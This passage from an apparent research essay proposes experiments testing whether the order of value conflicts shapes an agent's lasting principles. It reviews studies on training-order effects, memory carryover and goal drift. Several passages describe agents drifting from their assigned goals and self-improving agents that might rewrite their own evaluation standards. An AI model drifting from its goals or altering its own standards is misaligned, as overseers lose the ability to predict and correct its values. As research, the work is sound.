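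Clearing everything is therefore mainly a check for leaks, such as a file that a copy changed and the researchers forgot to restore. Deleting only the notes from the original conflicts, after ten shared sessions, would reveal more. If a gap remained, the early verdicts must have influenced what the copies wrote later. For an agent that can change its own weights, clearing all the notes would be a real test too.

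Another variation gives each copy its own random order. If these copies differ more from one another than copies that share an order, order matters in general, not just for the two sequences the researchers picked. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) makes a related comparison, testing an agent's final memory after five shuffled orders of coding tasks. But it compares accuracy, and two memories can be equally accurate while leading to different choices.

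The researchers could also give the copies time to compare and revise their stored principles and to reconsider the conflicts in other orders. *Evo-Memory* (2025) gives some reason to expect that this would shrink the gap. It compared agents that did easy tasks first with agents that did hard tasks first. Agents that kept refining their memories did well in both orders, while the results of simpler methods varied a lot. However, those tasks had a clear measure of success, which a conflict between candour and kindness lacks.

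Finally, the researchers could tell the copies that the order of the conflicts was arbitrary and may have affected their notes. Other copies should get a warning of similar length about an irrelevant bias, because any warning might make an agent more cautious. If the copies gave every option a probability near one half, the gap would vanish even though they hadn't resolved anything.

A warning may well reduce the gap without removing it. Dabas and colleagues found that neither instructions nor relevance filters fully stopped stored preferences from affecting unrelated tasks. A relevance filter would be especially unlikely to help here, because a note that puts candour before kindness is relevant to every new conflict between the two.

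### Possible results and the premises they test

The table shows what each result would support and which premise of the argument it tests.

| Result | What it would support | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|
| The gap fades over the shared sessions | Later experience outweighs the early order, which affects the route but not the end state | 3: earlier settlements constrain later ones |
| The gap persists, but only if the agent keeps its notes | Order can have a lasting effect, but the effect depends on how the memory works | 3: earlier settlements constrain later ones |
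| The gap grows | Early verdicts reinforce themselves, so a difference in order can become a large difference in goals | 5: the end state depends on order |
| The gap survives deliberate revision | The agent's values may not favour one resolution even after reflection | 2, in the stronger sense: dispositions do not fix one resolution |
| The gap vanishes when agents learn about order effects | The agent treats the influence as an error and can correct it | 4: the source of today's order effects will still operate in a later agent |

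If there is no gap even after one session, the researchers can compare the original verdicts between the two orders. Identical verdicts would count against premise 1 for these conflicts. If the verdicts differed, that would mean either that the effect was real but did not get into the notes, or that the notes had no influence.

A gap that fades may return later. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models which had lost much of their safe behaviour through later training regained it much faster than they first learned it, because the earlier training had left a hidden trace. An agent's notes could have a similar effect if the agent retrieved an old note only when a similar conflict came up. To test this, the researchers could present one of the original conflicts again after session 100 and see whether the gap reopens.

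A gap that survives revision is also ambiguous, because the copies might be bad at revising. Researchers could test this by planting an obvious mistake in every copy's notes, such as two principles that contradict each other. If the copies fix the mistake but keep the principles that separate the groups, poor revision is a less likely explanation.

### Studies that have run parts of the experiment

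The closest match to the core design uses training instead of notes. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, trained copies of a model on two sources of text, such as code and news, in opposite orders. For one small training step on each source, the difference between the two sets of weights is approximately

*η*²(*H*_B *g*_A − *H*_A *g*_B).

Here *η* is the step size, *g*_A is the gradient for source A, which determines the direction of training on it, and *H*_A describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. *g*_B and *H*_B are the same quantities for source B. Order matters because training on A changes the weights from which training on B starts. If moving the weights changed neither gradient, both *H* terms would be zero and the order would have no effect.

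Sweeney then gave both versions up to 16 further updates on identical text from a third source. In the 18 of 20 runs that began with the predicted trace, the median share of the trace remaining was 27% after four updates, 14% after eight and 7% after 16. The trace roughly halved each time the number of updates doubled. If it had kept fading at the rate seen between updates four and eight, about 4% would have remained after 16, so the fading seems to have slowed, though three medians are weak evidence. Sweeney measured one direction in the weights, not values or behaviour, and does not claim that the trace amounts to long-term memory.

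Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, compared different orders of training on preferences between responses. They proved that order makes no difference if every stage of training reaches its exact optimum, because each source of preferences then adds a fixed amount to the relative log-probability of any two responses, regardless of what came before.

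Real training stops short of the optimum, so they also tested models from four families on up to nine sources. They compared the effect of changing the order with the effect of changing only the random seed, much as the proposed experiment compares distances between groups with distances within them. Changing the order never had more than twice the effect of changing the seed, so order could still have a real effect, but not a very large one.

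*OrthAlign* (2025) comes closer to a value conflict, because it trained models on harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. It describes its method as robust to order, with average scores of 79.59% when harmlessness came first and 77.27% when helpfulness did. But the individual scores differed more, and each value did better when it came last. Helpfulness scored 71% when it came last and 62% when it came first, and harmlessness scored 93% and 88%, respectively. Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs, but it shows why the proposed experiment should compare verdicts on each conflict rather than overall scores.

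*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) bears on whether an early influence needs memory to last. Its simulated learners first learned rules of conduct from humans, then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only finishing the task. Afterwards, networks that kept replaying their stored experience broke the rules with a probability of at most 0.0001, while those without replay always broke them.

In the reverse order, networks with full replay went through 2,000 generations in the sandbox and then 20,000 with humans, and still broke the rules about 10% of the time. The effect of the early experience lasted, but it may not have lasted because the experience came first. The sandbox made up about 9% of all generations, so the networks may have been matching the overall mix of their experience, which would be the same in any order.

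Other studies did not test order, but they show that memory can change what agents do. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), when an agent kept its own persona but received another agent's memories, its measured behaviour fell between that of the two original agents. In *mini-psych-agent* (2026), memory made agents more likely than people to repeat their earlier decisions, and the effect was strongest when the memory was cumulative. Such repetition could help an early verdict last.

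### Whether carryover predicts lasting divergence

A lasting gap would show that order can affect an agent's values, but not that carryover is a sign of that effect, since the two could have separate causes. Researchers could test this by running the opposite-order experiment on many models and measuring each one's order sensitivity within a single context, for example with Armstrong's method. If carryover and lasting divergence share a cause, as premise 4 requires, models with more carryover should tend to have larger gaps after 100 sessions.

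The main difficulty is the number of models. With *n* models, a correlation reaches the 5% level only if its size exceeds

*t* / √(*t*² + *n* − 2),

where *t* is a standard cutoff that depends on *n*. For 12 models *t* is 2.23, so the correlation must exceed about 0.58. For 22 models, the number Armstrong tested, it must exceed about 0.42.

If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 12 models would have about a one in four chance of detecting it, and a study of 22 models a little under one in two. Researchers would need about 47 models for an 80% chance. Small studies that did find a significant correlation would also overestimate it, since with 12 models, a correlation below 0.58 would not be significant. An observed correlation of 0.58 in 12 models would be compatible with true values from about 0.01 to 0.87.

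These figures assume that the models are independent, which they usually are not. Sixteen of Armstrong's 22 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they probably share much of their training data and methods. Differences in capability could also produce a misleading correlation, because more capable models might both show less carryover and keep better notes, even if neither causes the other. Comparing only models of similar capability would reduce this problem, but would leave fewer models to compare.

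Researchers could get more data by comparing conflicts within one agent. With 200 conflicts, they could check whether the conflicts most sensitive to order in a single context are also those on which the two groups still disagree after 100 sessions. This would test whether carryover reveals the conflicts that an agent has not settled, though it would not show which models are most likely to diverge.

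Yang and colleagues measured how much a worked example of one programming task helped or hindered a model on another task in the same context. They used these results to choose what eight agents would experience and store in memory. Tasks that helped in context also helped all eight agents through memory. Tasks that hindered in context made only four of the agents worse, while the other four still improved. The in-context effect therefore predicted the direction of the stored effect in 12 of 16 cases, but did no better than chance for interference.

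Predictors that seem reasonable can also fail. Menon and colleagues tested whether models that follow the system prompt over a conflicting user message are also better at resisting goal drift. Qwen3-235B was third best at following the system prompt, but it drifted in several settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user instead, yet resisted drift better in those settings. The study covered only eight models and results varied widely between runs, so it could have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no support for assuming one.

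### Evidence that should count for little

Larger order effects within a context would do little to strengthen the analogy, because they might reflect a stronger response bias, and even a large effect on the next answer can fade quickly. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap between learning and retention. When most of the stored experience was likely to interfere, the agent HippoRAG-v2 gained the most over its starting level on the programming tasks, an average of 7.0 percentage points, but fell an average of 16.2 points short of the level it had reached after some helpful practice.

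An agent's statements about its commitments are also weak evidence. If its notes put candour first, it can say it is committed to candour simply by repeating them, whether or not it would be candid in a hard case. In Menon and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically seemed to identify the correct goal after taking over from a model that had drifted, but struggled to pursue it.

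Agreement on easy cases is equally uninformative. Two groups of copies might agree that an editor should not praise a manuscript that contains dangerous medical advice, and still disagree about an ordinary bad novel. Averaging in easy cases can also hide a real gap. If the groups differ by 0.3 on ten close conflicts and not at all on 90 easy ones, the average gap is only 0.03. Researchers should therefore choose the test conflicts in advance, using fresh copies without notes to find the ones on which the agent is nearly evenly divided.

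### Agents that change how they evaluate

No present test can study an agent that changes its own methods of evaluation. In the version that allows revision, the copies can rewrite their principles, but the same fixed weights still determine how they interpret those principles and what they accept as a good reason to change them. A copy could write a new rule for judging revisions, but it would apply that rule with the same weights.

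Existing systems also keep part of the evaluation out of the agent's control. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, the agents could revise their value statements, but the safety rules stayed fixed and a separate program scored their work. The paper also mentions Hyperagents, a system that can edit the procedure it uses to produce its next modification, but an agent can do this without changing what it counts as an improvement.

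An agent that could also change its standards might behave very differently from the copies in the experiment, whose standards stay fixed. Two groups whose gap had closed by session 100 could separate again if they later adopted different standards. A lasting gap could also close if both groups arrived at a standard that condemned their earlier choices. Researchers could still compare the verdicts of such agents if they existed, but they could not learn from the copies how those agents would change.
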